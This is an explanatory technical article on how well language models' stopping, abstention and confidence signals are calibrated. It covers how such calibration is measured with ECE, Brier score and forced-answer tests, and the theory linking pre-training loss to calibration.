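# How well calibrated are language models' self-reported control signals, and does calibration depend on pre-training scale?

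## What is a control signal, and what would it mean for one to be calibrated?

A control signal is a number or token that a language model emits and that determines whether the model ends the text, continues reasoning, declines to answer, calls an outside tool, or hands the task to a person or another model. Most of these signals are probabilities or are derived from one. A signal is calibrated if its probability matches how often the event it predicts happens. Researchers ask whether engineers can rely on these numbers as stated, and whether pre-training at larger scale (more parameters, text, and compute) makes them more accurate.

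### From text to probabilities

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries or more. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce everything a chatbot writes, a program repeatedly draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

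The last layer of the network computes a score z(v) for each token v, known as its logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

The user sets the temperature, τ. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and in the limit as τ approaches zero, the program always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

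A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token. Developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next. Baptista and colleagues show that, for a flexible enough model, this training objective reaches its minimum when the model's probabilities equal those of the text. Post-training is the training that follows, usually more text prediction on a smaller set of worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples instead of collected text, and a penalty commonly keeps the new probabilities close to the old ones.

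### Tokens that act as commands

Some tokens in the vocabulary don't represent text. The most familiar is the end-of-sequence token, or EOS. The model gives it a probability at every step, just as it does for a word like "the", and the text ends when the program draws it. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, also have a token that marks the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer.

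Tool calls work the same way. OpenAI (2025) lists seven special tokens in its guide to the text format of its gpt-oss models, and two of them are signals to stop generating. One marks a finished answer and the other marks a request for a tool. When asked about the weather in San Francisco, for example, the model writes the name of a weather function, the city, and the tool-call marker. The surrounding program then stops generation, runs the function, adds the result to the text, and restarts the model. The token works as a command only because someone wrote the program to respond to it. OpenAI instructs developers to replace the end-of-answer marker with an ordinary end-of-message marker when they store a conversation.

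The stopping probability is the probability that the model stops at this step, given that it has not stopped earlier. These probabilities compound across steps. If EOS has a probability of 0.01 at every step, 63% of runs end within 100 tokens, and at 0.02, 87% do.

Researchers partly choose what counts as stopping. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of which numbers models pick, had to define it because "1" is also the beginning of "17", so the probability of the answer 1 has to include the probability of stopping right after the "1". The study added up the probabilities of EOS, chat end markers, and line breaks, since a plain-text answer often ends with a new line. Counting only EOS would have given a lower stopping probability for the same network.

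### Four forms of the signal

The most direct control signal is the probability a model assigns to a special token. The model produces this probability as part of its ordinary output, and it takes effect through sampling, with no further interpretation.

An exit gate is a small trained unit in networks that run the same block of layers several times before predicting a token. After each pass, it outputs a probability of stopping. This probability is also the model's own report, though it never appears in the generated text.

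A model can also state a number in words, as in "I am 80% sure", which researchers call verbalised confidence. The model reports this number indirectly, because the program samples the tokens for "80%" from a distribution. The number has an effect only if software uses it or it influences the rest of the text. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, relies on verbalised confidence because the model can include it in its response and users can elicit it without access to the network's internals. For comparison, the study uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which an outside program computes afterwards.

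That mean is an example of the remaining form, the readout, which is a score that someone computes from the model's states or outputs after training. Entropy is another, and so is a probe, a small predictor fitted to the network's internal activations. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, fitted a predictor of when to stop reasoning and left the language model unchanged. A good readout shows that the network's states or outputs carry the information, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it to produce its own stopping token. The first can be true without the second. For example, Liu and Wang also found that the token closing the reasoning is often among the ten most probable at the end of a sentence, but words such as "wait" or "but" are more probable.

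One network can supply several of these signals at once. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) obtained one score by showing a model its own proposed answer and reading the probability it assigned to that answer being true. They obtained another from an extra output unit trained to predict whether the model would get a question right. The forms also disagree with one another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared token-based and verbalised confidence in four models. Each separately predicted whether the model would abstain, but verbalised confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A calibration result for one form is therefore weak evidence about another, even in the same model.

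### What calibration means

A model might give stopping a probability of 0.3 at 100 points across many different texts. If the signal is calibrated, about 30 of those points should be stops. Chance alone would put the count anywhere from roughly 21 to 39 in 95% of such samples, so tests of calibration need a great many points.

Calibration is a property of groups of decisions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) stresses that it doesn't guarantee that any single decision is right, even when the signal is high. The choice of group also matters, because a signal that is too high on mathematics and too low on letters can still be calibrated over the two combined.

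Calibration alone doesn't make a signal useful. Suppose one token in 500 in some collection of texts is the last of its text. A model that gave EOS a probability of 0.002 after every token would be perfectly calibrated over the collection, but it would lack discrimination, the ability to rank the real stopping points above the others. Conversely, a signal can rank every point correctly and still be miscalibrated, with every probability ten times too small.

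### Calibrated to what?

One of the two meanings of "should be a stop" is that the reference text stops there. A signal is calibrated to the text if the reference text stops at a fraction p of the points where the model's stopping probability is p. The reference texts have to come from outside the model, because any model's stopping probabilities match, by construction, how often its own samples stop at temperature 1.

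The other meaning is that stopping there is the right decision. A signal is calibrated to the outcome if, among decisions to which it gives probability p of being right, a fraction p are right. Whether a signal is calibrated therefore depends on how "right" is defined. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives the example of a trace (a recorded piece of reasoning) in which a model works out an angle in a pie chart. The model reaches the correct answer, 107 degrees, after 1,235 tokens, changes it to 106, then returns to 107 and stays there from token 1,573 onward. Whether token 1,235 was a good place to stop depends on whether "right" means that the answer is correct or that it has settled.

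The two kinds of calibration differ when the training texts themselves stop in the wrong places. Suppose every training solution reaches the correct answer by the end of the second paragraph, then keeps checking and restating it until the solution ends after the seventh, eighth, ninth or tenth paragraph, each equally often. A model that has learned these texts perfectly gives stopping a probability of 0 after the second paragraph, 1/4 after the seventh, 1/3 after the eighth, 1/2 after the ninth and 1 after the tenth. It is perfectly calibrated to the text, and its solutions have the same distribution of lengths as the training texts, but it always stops at least five paragraphs too late.

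Imitation produces this result by design. When a model learns to copy a text, Brown and colleagues point out, the loss at each token z before the end splits into two parts,

−log(1 − p) − log q(z),

where p is the stopping probability and q(z) is the probability of token z given that the text goes on. The first part pushes p down wherever the text went on, whether or not there was any point in going on.

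Real reasoning traces do look like the rambling solutions. Brown and colleagues cut the traces of Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, at many points and prompted it for an answer at each cut. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, 87.8% of the traces contained an early correct answer that never changed afterwards. In those traces, the answer first appeared at a median of 21.1% of the length. The probability of the model's closing token ranked settled correct points above other points only 53.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After that token was trained on whether the answer had settled, this rose to about 83%.

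These percentages measure discrimination, and the study did not test whether the closing token was calibrated to any text. Qwen3-4B has been through post-training, so the finding does not bear directly on base models in the sense used here, although Brown and colleagues call the untreated model their base. It does show that the probability of the token that ends the reasoning can be nearly unrelated to whether ending it is right.

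The surplus text probably comes from how developers reward reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves, in a simplified model where each step advances, idles or stops, that rewarding only correctness leads to over-thinking, because idling isn't penalized. A second language model trained to imitate such traces learns to stop late too. An experiment in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) fits this account: small models trained on long traces gave more redundant answers than those trained on short ones. However, the traces came from different systems, so they differed in more than length.

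The two kinds of calibration sometimes coincide. If the reference texts are multiple-choice questions with correct answer keys, the next letter in the text is the right answer, so a model whose probabilities match the text is also right as often as those probabilities imply. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that next-token calibration is meaningful in such formats because the whole response is a single token. It is harder to interpret for open-ended questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different tokens with the same meaning. It is harder still for decisions about when to stop, because collected text shows where writers stopped but seldom whether they should have.

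A signal trained to stop at the right moment will therefore usually have to depart from the text. If calibration to the text falls after post-training, the fall may be damage or a necessary result of better decisions, and we can tell which only by testing the signal against outcomes.

### What depends on the number

The probability a model assigns to the end-of-sequence (EOS) token is the actual chance of stopping only when sampling at temperature 1. If EOS has probability 0.3 and the only other token has probability 0.7, the chance of stopping falls to about 0.16 at temperature 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding.

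Miscalibration also affects computing budgets. A constant stopping probability of 0.001 per token implies an average of 1,000 further tokens. If the true probability is 0.0005, the operator pays for an average of 2,000.

Decisions about when to hand over to a human depend even more directly on the number. Suppose a wrong automatic decision costs 100 and a human review costs 5. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%, so a system should act alone on a decision marked 0.97, at an expected loss of 3. If decisions marked 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is 10, twice the cost of the review. Brom and Weigang studied such thresholds in models that return a probability for each option a caller supplies. In 147 of 190 evaluations, thresholds that appeared to meet a target accuracy on a sample of data did not meet it reliably.

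Checking a run repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. *StopLoss* (2026) describes a monitor that scores an agent's run after step 5 and every third step after that, using the probability of the answer "abort" relative to "continue" and "deliver". The monitor ends the run if any score exceeds a threshold. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, ten checks would end about 18% of good runs, so the method sets the threshold using the highest score from each successful run.

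Some rules work without calibration. *ThinkBrake* (2025) ends the reasoning when the closing token's log-probability comes within a set margin of the most likely token's. Anyone with enough labelled examples can tune this margin by trial and error, even if the log-probabilities aren't calibrated, but they must retune it whenever the model or task changes enough to shift the log-probabilities.

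## How is the calibration of a control signal measured?

A calibration test needs a set of points and, for each one, the signal's value and a record of what happened. Suppose a tester takes 100 sentence endings from human-written answers and records the model's stopping probability at each one and whether the answer ended there. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model gives only three different probabilities.

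| Stopping probability | Points | Stops | Share that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. The points for a calibrated signal follow the diagonal. This signal's points lie below the diagonal at 0.1 and 0.8, where the model predicts too many stops, and above it at 0.4, where the model predicts too few. Real signals take thousands of values, so testers group them into bins and plot one point per bin. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends plotting each point at the bin's mean probability, because the bin's centre is misleading when predictions cluster to one side.

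The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |s_b − p_b|

Here n_b of the N points fall in bin b, s_b is the share of them that stopped, and p_b is their mean stopping probability. In the example, ECE = 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.09, so the stated probability is off by nine percentage points on average.

Studies choose their bins and events differently. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions and, for multiple-choice questions, counted only the most likely answer. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most common choice is 15 equal-width bins. Two published ECEs can therefore differ even if the models behave identically.

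### Calibration and discrimination

In the example, 30 of the 100 answers stopped. A constant signal of 0.30 would have an ECE of zero, better than the model's 0.09, even though it would not distinguish the answers that stopped from those that didn't.

The Brier score exposes the difference. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stopping probability and y is 1 if the text stopped and 0 if it went on. Lower is better. The model scores 0.149 and the constant signal 0.21. (Always saying 0.5 scores 0.25.) The Brier score is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. As Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, it splits into a calibration error and a refinement error, the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the signal's values:

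mean of (p − y)² = Σ (n_b/N)(p_b − s_b)² + Σ (n_b/N) s_b(1 − s_b)

The two parts of the loss are 0.0093 and 0.1397 for the model, and 0 and 0.21 for the constant signal. Nearly all of the model's loss is in the second part, which comes from uncertainty that relabelling its three values could not remove.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stop has a higher stopping probability than a randomly chosen non-stop, with ties counting half. The model's AUROC is 0.83, and the constant signal's is 0.5, the same as guessing. If the model's probabilities were all ten times smaller, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but its ECE would rise to 0.27. In practice, calibration can also improve much more than AUROC, as it did for self-evaluation when Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples in the prompt.

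How much harm a given ECE does depends on the decision. If a wrong stop and a missed stop are equally bad, the best rule is to stop above 0.5, and correcting the model's three values to 0.04, 0.50 and 0.65 gains nothing. If a wrong stop has a loss of 2 and a missed stop a loss of 1, the best threshold is 2/3. The model then stops at the 20 points marked 0.8, for a total loss of 14, when going on would have given a loss of 13. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2026) turns this excess loss into a metric. The paper's tasks included choosing between calling a tool, asking for more information and abstaining. The metric predicted how much recalibration would improve decisions, whereas ECE was mostly uncorrelated with the improvement.

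Tomov and colleagues also argue that calibration doesn't help selective prediction, in which a system answers only some questions. This is true when the system answers a fixed share of questions, because only the ranking of the signals matters then. But a rule such as "hand over below 0.95" depends on the signal's actual value.

### Smoothing out the bins

A tiny change in a signal can change ECE sharply if it moves points across a bin edge. Suppose a model gives a stopping probability of 0.5 at every point, and the text stops at half of them, so ECE is zero. If the model instead gives 0.49 wherever the text goes on and 0.51 wherever it stops, ECE is still zero when both values share a bin, but it jumps to 0.49 when a bin edge lies at 0.5.

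Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a weighted average over nearby predictions:

smECE = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(t, p_i)(y_i − p_i)| dt, with t running from 0 to 1

K is a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. With the width of 0.05 that Nakkiran and colleagues used, the altered signal has a smoothed ECE of 0.078. If the two values were 0.499 and 0.501, it would be 0.008, so a smaller change to the signal produces a smaller smoothed ECE. Błasiok and Nakkiran instead set the width from the data, in proportion to the resulting error. On one of their datasets, ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and smoothed ECE was 0.138.

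### One token or the whole vocabulary

The usual ECE covers only the most likely token at each position. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed a weighted ECE that covers the whole distribution:

weighted ECE = (1/L) Σ |Σ P(v)(δ(v) − P(v))|

The outer sum runs over bins. The inner sum runs over every token v, at each of the L positions, whose probability P(v) falls in that bin. The term δ(v) is 1 if v is the token that came next and 0 otherwise.

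Take a vocabulary of three words to which a model always gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Over ten positions, the first word comes next five times, the second never, and the third five times. ECE is zero, because the most likely word has probability 0.5 and is right half the time. Weighted ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.15. (Kumar and Sarawagi's own three-word example contains a slip. They compare the distributions 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0, 0.5, 0.5 when the first word is correct, and report 0.42 and 0.50, but the formula gives 0.50 for both.)

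Weighted ECE is a poor test of stopping. If EOS should have a probability of 0.01 and the model gives it 0.02, the error of 0.01 is weighted by 0.02 and adds only 0.0002 to the total. *Full-ECE* (2024) pools the probabilities of all tokens in shared bins, because most tokens are too rare in a test set to score individually. EOS then shares its bins with thousands of other tokens, whose errors can hide its own. Sorting whole distributions into bins doesn't solve the problem either, since this method fails as the number of classes grows (*V-ECE*, 2026).

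The simplest remedy is to score stop events alone. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) defines an ECE for a single class by treating that class as the positive outcome and all others as the negative one. For EOS, the outcome at each position is whether the text stops there. Kumar and Sarawagi similarly plotted EOS separately and found it much worse calibrated than other frequent tokens.

### Why stopping is a hard case

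Even this score can be small when the error is serious, because stops are rare and the model decides whether to stop at every token. Suppose the true stopping probability is 0.01 at every token and the model assigns 0.02. The ECE for EOS is only 0.01, and the Brier score rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0100, but the expected length falls from 100 tokens to 50.

The ratio of stated to true probabilities is what matters here. A tester can measure it by adding up the stopping probabilities at all positions and dividing by the number of stops. In 1,000 texts with an average of 100 tokens, this model predicts 2,000 stops where there are 1,000. The error is also easy to see on the log-odds scale, on which p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). The distance between 0.01 and 0.02 is 0.70 on that scale, compared with 0.04 between 0.50 and 0.51. Błasiok and Nakkiran extend smoothed ECE to this scale, which suits rare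 events much better than a fixed width of 0.05.

The choice of bins also affects the result. With ten bins of equal width, nearly every stopping probability falls in the lowest bin, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel. If half the points have probability 0.01 and should have 0.03, and the other half have 0.03 and should have 0.01, the ECE is zero. Bins with equal numbers of points separate low values better, but the top bin may then hold everything from 0.02 to 0.9. A tester can also restrict the test to sentence endings, which removes the many mid-sentence positions where stopping is implausible. The tester must choose these positions without looking at where the texts ended, because a calibrated signal need not be high at every real stop.

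Another check is to compare lengths. The stopping probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, which statisticians call hazards, fix the distribution of the length T:

P(T = n) = p_n · (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_(n−1))

*Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this relation to calculate expected length from EOS probabilities alone, in models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. In left-to-right models the hazard depends on the text so far, so *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives the chance that a text exceeds n tokens as the average of the product (1 − p_1)…(1 − p_n) over possible texts.

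The tester should compare the whole distribution of lengths, because the means can match even when the distributions differ. Suppose half the texts in a collection are short replies that stop with probability 0.1 per token, and half are essays that stop with probability 0.001. The mean length is 505 tokens. A model that gives a stop probability of 1/505 at every token is calibrated over the collection and predicts the right mean. But it predicts that 2% of texts end within ten tokens, when 33% do.

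### How much data is enough

Even a perfectly calibrated signal can have a positive ECE, because each bin's observed share differs a little from its true value by chance, and the formula takes absolute values, so these differences don't cancel. With the three values in the opening table and 100 points, such a signal would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so more than half of the ECE of 0.09 could be noise.

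Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They generated data from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores imitated those of an image classifier, computed a version of ECE on samples of 200, and repeated this a million times. The measured error was systematically large. Bins with equal numbers of points gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with sample size. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the bias can differ between models and so reverse a comparison of their calibration, and it proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias.

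The precision of an estimated stopping probability depends far more on the number of texts than on the number of tokens, because each text supplies one stop. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of stops. A million tokens of reasoning, split into traces of 10,000 tokens, contain 100 stops, so the 95% margin is about 20% of the estimate either way. Lane describes bootstrapping, in which the tester draws many new datasets from the original with replacement and measures how much the score varies. Here the tester should redraw whole texts, since tokens from the same text aren't independent.

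Length limits also make calibration harder to measure. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats an output that reaches its token limit as censored, meaning the tester knows that it lasted at least that long, but not when it would have ended or whether it would have been correct. Suppose the true stopping probability is 0.01 per token and the limit is 100 tokens. About 37% of outputs reach the limit. If the tester counts these as stops, the estimated stopping probability is 0.016. If the tester discards them, it is 0.024. Counting their tokens as opportunities to stop, but not counting the outputs as stops, gives the correct estimate of 0.01.

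### Was it right to stop?

Measuring calibration to the text requires only a record of where the reference texts stop. To measure calibration to the outcome, we need two answers from the model at each point, the one it would give if it stopped there and the one it would reach if it continued.

Researchers get both as Brown and colleagues did, by forcing answers at earlier points in a finished trace. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) cut the recorded reasoning at a chosen token, leave the text before it unchanged, append the closing marker and the words "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B reasons for 1,060 tokens to work out a person's age from a ratio, and the correct answer is 109. The forced answer was 99 at 0 and 128 tokens, 112 at 256, 119 at 384, and 109 at 512, 768 and 1,024. Stopping at 256 tokens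 would therefore have given a wrong answer, while stopping at 512 would have given the correct one and saved about half the reasoning.

Three definitions of a right stop are in use. They agree in that example but can differ in others. The table applies them to three invented runs, each with four forced answers to a question whose correct answer is 8.

| Forced answers | Correct now | Never changes again | Going on brings no gain |
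|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 8, 8, 8 | 2nd to 4th | 2nd to 4th | 2nd to 4th |
| 5, 7, 9, 9 | none | 3rd and 4th | all |
| 5, 8, 9, 9 | 2nd | 3rd and 4th | all |

"Correct now" is the most direct definition. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) applies it to each intermediate answer in a trace. But it requires an answer key. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Thought calibration* that a model may never solve some questions, and for those questions this definition gives no good place to stop. They also tested whether the current answer matches the final one, which needs no answer key. This is slightly looser than "never changes again", because a model can reach its final answer, switch to another, and switch back.

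Dong and colleagues use the last definition, under which stopping is safe if the answer is correct now or the full run ends up wrong anyway. This definition suits an operator who wants to save computation without losing correct answers, but it compares each point only with the end of the run. So in the bottom row of the table, it marks the first point as safe even though one more step would have produced the correct answer.

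The choice of label affects how well a stopping rule works. Dong and colleagues trained the same rule on two of these labels and held both versions to a target of losing at most 5% of questions. On mathematics with two Qwen3 models, the version trained on "no gain" saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points more tokens than the version trained on "correct now", but "correct now" did better in three of their 15 combinations of model and task. *TERMINATOR* (2026) retrained two of Wu and colleagues' predictors on four other models and found that the predictor of correctness performed better across its test sets than the predictor of agreement with the final answer.

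Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can also produce an answer it had not yet settled on. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) forced answers from identical stretches of reasoning with two differently worded requests. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers therefore depend on how the request is worded, and a tester who takes them as the model's settled view will mislabel those points.

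The same study shows why it is useful to continue the run after the stopping point. A rule that stopped once 12 successive forced answers agreed gave a different final answer from the full run in 216 cases. Continuing changed the answer from wrong to right in 155 of these, from one wrong answer to another in 45, and from right to wrong in 16. Without the continuation, the tester could have counted the wrong answers but couldn't have known that 155 of them would be corrected.

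The format of the answer also affects measured accuracy. Dong and colleagues force an answer at the end of the full reasoning as well as earlier, so that early and late answers differ only in how much reasoning came before. For one small model on school arithmetic, the final forced answer was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the response the model wrote without forcing. If they had compared early forced answers with unforced final ones, they would have wrongly attributed part of that gap to early stopping.

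A single continuation is also only one sample of what the model might have done. When Dong and colleagues repeated one comparison with new samples, the learned rule's advantage over a fixed token limit ranged from −5.2 to +3.4 points. Estimating the gain from continuing at a particular point would require many continuations from that point, which multiplies the compute needed.

### Reference text or the model's own output

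Kumar and Sarawagi tested token probabilities on reference translations, giving the model the true preceding words at each step. This practice, called teacher forcing, matches how the model was trained, and the reference shows where each sentence ends. In use, however, the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) argues for testing under those conditions, because a model trained only on correct text may behave differently after an error.

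A model's stopping probability can be much worse calibrated on its own outputs than on reference text. For example, a model might be perfectly calibrated on reference texts that average 100 tokens, but fall into a repetitive loop in 1% of its own outputs. If its stopping probability drops to 0.0001 per token in a loop, each loop lasts 10,000 tokens on average, which roughly doubles the mean output length. A test on reference text would miss this because that text contains no loops.

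The model's output doesn't show where the text should have ended, so the tester needs outside data, such as the lengths of reference answers to the same prompts or labels for whether each stop was right. To test the calibration of answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many responses to each question at temperature 1, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They then compared that confidence with how often the largest group was correct.

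### What access the test needs

To score EOS on reference text, a tester must supply the text and get the probability of EOS at every position, including the many where EOS is far from the most likely token. An interface that returns only generated text, or only the few most likely tokens, isn't enough. Dong and colleagues chose open-weight models because they needed the token probabilities of every forced answer. Testing exit gates and predictors that read internal activations requires access to the network itself.

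A tester who has only the model's text can still check verbalised confidence, compare output lengths, and use sampling frequencies as Nakkiran and colleagues did. But small stopping probabilities take many samples to measure. Estimating a probability of 0.01 at one position with a standard error of 0.002 would require about 2,500 samples of the next token.

Recorded probabilities may also differ from the ones used to sample tokens. Dong and colleagues generated Qwen3's reasoning at temperature 0.6 and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Under those settings, a closing token with a recorded probability of 0.01 cannot end the reasoning if it ranks 21st, so the tester has to apply the same settings to the recorded probabilities before comparing them with the observed stops.

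## Why might pre-training produce calibrated probabilities at all?

During pre-training, developers adjust the network to lower its cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This can produce calibrated probabilities even though developers don't check how often the model's predictions come true, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

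Suppose a model gives the same stopping probability p at many points, and the text stops at 30% of them. The average loss from predicting whether the text stops is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.765 at p = 0.1, 0.611 at p = 0.3 and 0.693 at p = 0.5. Its slope, −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), is zero only at p = 0.3. The same reasoning works for any other frequency, so cross-entropy is a proper loss, like the Brier score.

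The calculation assumes that p can move freely. In a real network, changing one prediction changes others, and the predictions with the lowest achievable loss may be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan et al., 2023) gives an example with two equally common classes of points on a line. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The chance that a point belongs to the second class is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest loss passes through about 0.81 at x = 1, so points with predictions just below 0.81 belong to the second class half the time, while points with predictions just above it always do. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would be calibrated but would have a higher loss.

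### Gains that training should not leave

A better argument requires only that no simple adjustment to the model would lower its loss further, even if that loss isn't the lowest possible. Nakkiran and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms). They argue that training to minimise this loss should already have made such an easy improvement.

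For yes-or-no predictions, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers the loss. The best relabelling replaces each stated probability with the observed frequency, which lowers the loss unless the two already match. Logistic regression can be miscalibrated because it can't relabel its outputs, whereas a deep network can do so with a few extra layers.

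Nakkiran and colleagues extend this result to answers that are many tokens long. They define the model's confidence as the total probability of the most likely group of answers with the same meaning. The permitted adjustments multiply the probability of every answer in that group by a factor that depends only on the confidence, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. They prove that, on a given collection of questions and reference answers, the confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment lowers the cross-entropy loss.

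A derivative explains why. Take all the questions with confidence c, and let a be the share of them whose reference answer falls in the most likely group. If the factor is exp(t), the slope of the average loss at t = 0 is

c − a

When confidence exceeds accuracy, the slope is positive, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. When they are equal, the slope is zero, and this point is the minimum because the loss is convex in t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a simpler version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by scaling the probabilities of all texts above a single threshold. The slope is then the difference between the share of training texts above that threshold and the share of the model's own texts above it. Checking a single threshold is a weaker test than ECE, which covers the whole range of probabilities.

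Nakkiran and colleagues also prove a version of the result for models that are nearly calibrated. For a yes-or-no event, it implies that a model with a calibration error of e could reduce its loss by at least 2e² nats. That is at least 0.02 nats for an error of 0.1, but may be as little as 0.0002 for an error of 0.01, so correcting small errors may barely reduce the training loss.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

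The theorem doesn't show that any actual model is calibrated. To show that, Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps, which they have only partly proved.

The argument depends on pre-training removing every gain that is easy for the network to learn. Błasiok and colleagues cite a proof that minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks removes nearly all the gains that small networks could represent. The proof holds only if training finds the minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a real language model. The gain must also be measured on new text. They suggest that an earlier generation of image classifiers was badly calibrated because developers trained them until they fitted a small dataset perfectly, so their loss on training data was a poor guide to their loss on new data. Language models usually see so much text that the two losses are nearly the same.

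The other step concerns which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model can change the probability of a whole answer only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the required change is to multiply each token's probability by

1 + (exp(t) − 1) · g

and then rescale, where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the most likely group if that token comes next. Suppose a model gives "Paris" answers a total probability of 0.7 and needs to lower it to 0.6. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1; if it is "Rome", g is 0; and if it is "It's", which fits either answer, g is 0.7. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" falls by a seventh, that of "Rome" rises by a third, and that of "It's" stays the same. If the model writes "It's", it makes the correction at the next token instead.

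A small circuit can do this arithmetic if it has the values of g, so the adjustment should be easy when the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. The proof covers only whether the network could represent the adjustment. The claim that training would find it is still a conjecture.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested whether correcting models' next-token probabilities would lower their loss. They fitted corrections for 45 publicly released models on some recent web texts and measured the loss on others. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. This result supports the assumption, but as they point out, small gains don't rule out larger errors that the corrections missed.

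Like the Brier score, the average loss is a poor check on stopping. Predicting a stopping probability of 0.02 when the true value is 0.01 adds only 0.003 nats per token. For a model with a loss of 2.5 nats per token, the study's limit of 0.34% is 0.0085 nats, nearly three times as much. A serious stopping error could therefore fit within that limit.

### Testing the argument on questions and answers

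Nakkiran and colleagues tested their argument in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school arithmetic, mostly competition-level mathematics, trivia, and factual questions that the set's creators selected to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each evaluation covered up to 10,000 questions, and each prompt included five worked examples.

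The examples showed the model whether to respond with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The signal was again the share of responses in the largest group, out of 50 sampled per question, and the event was that this group matched the reference answer. To form the groups, the researchers compared final answers directly in most of the mathematics tests and used another language model for the rest. Since the reference answers were meant to be correct, calibration to the text and calibration to the outcome coincide in this test.

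Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence, even though next-token training never groups answers by meaning. Their calibration did not clearly depend on size. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. This is consistent with the theory, which covers only training with cross-entropy.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On the competition-level set, for example, Qwen3-8B-Base had a smoothed calibration error between 0.01 and 0.04 in both direct styles but about 0.20 with reasoning. The questions were the same, so their difficulty alone can't explain the difference.

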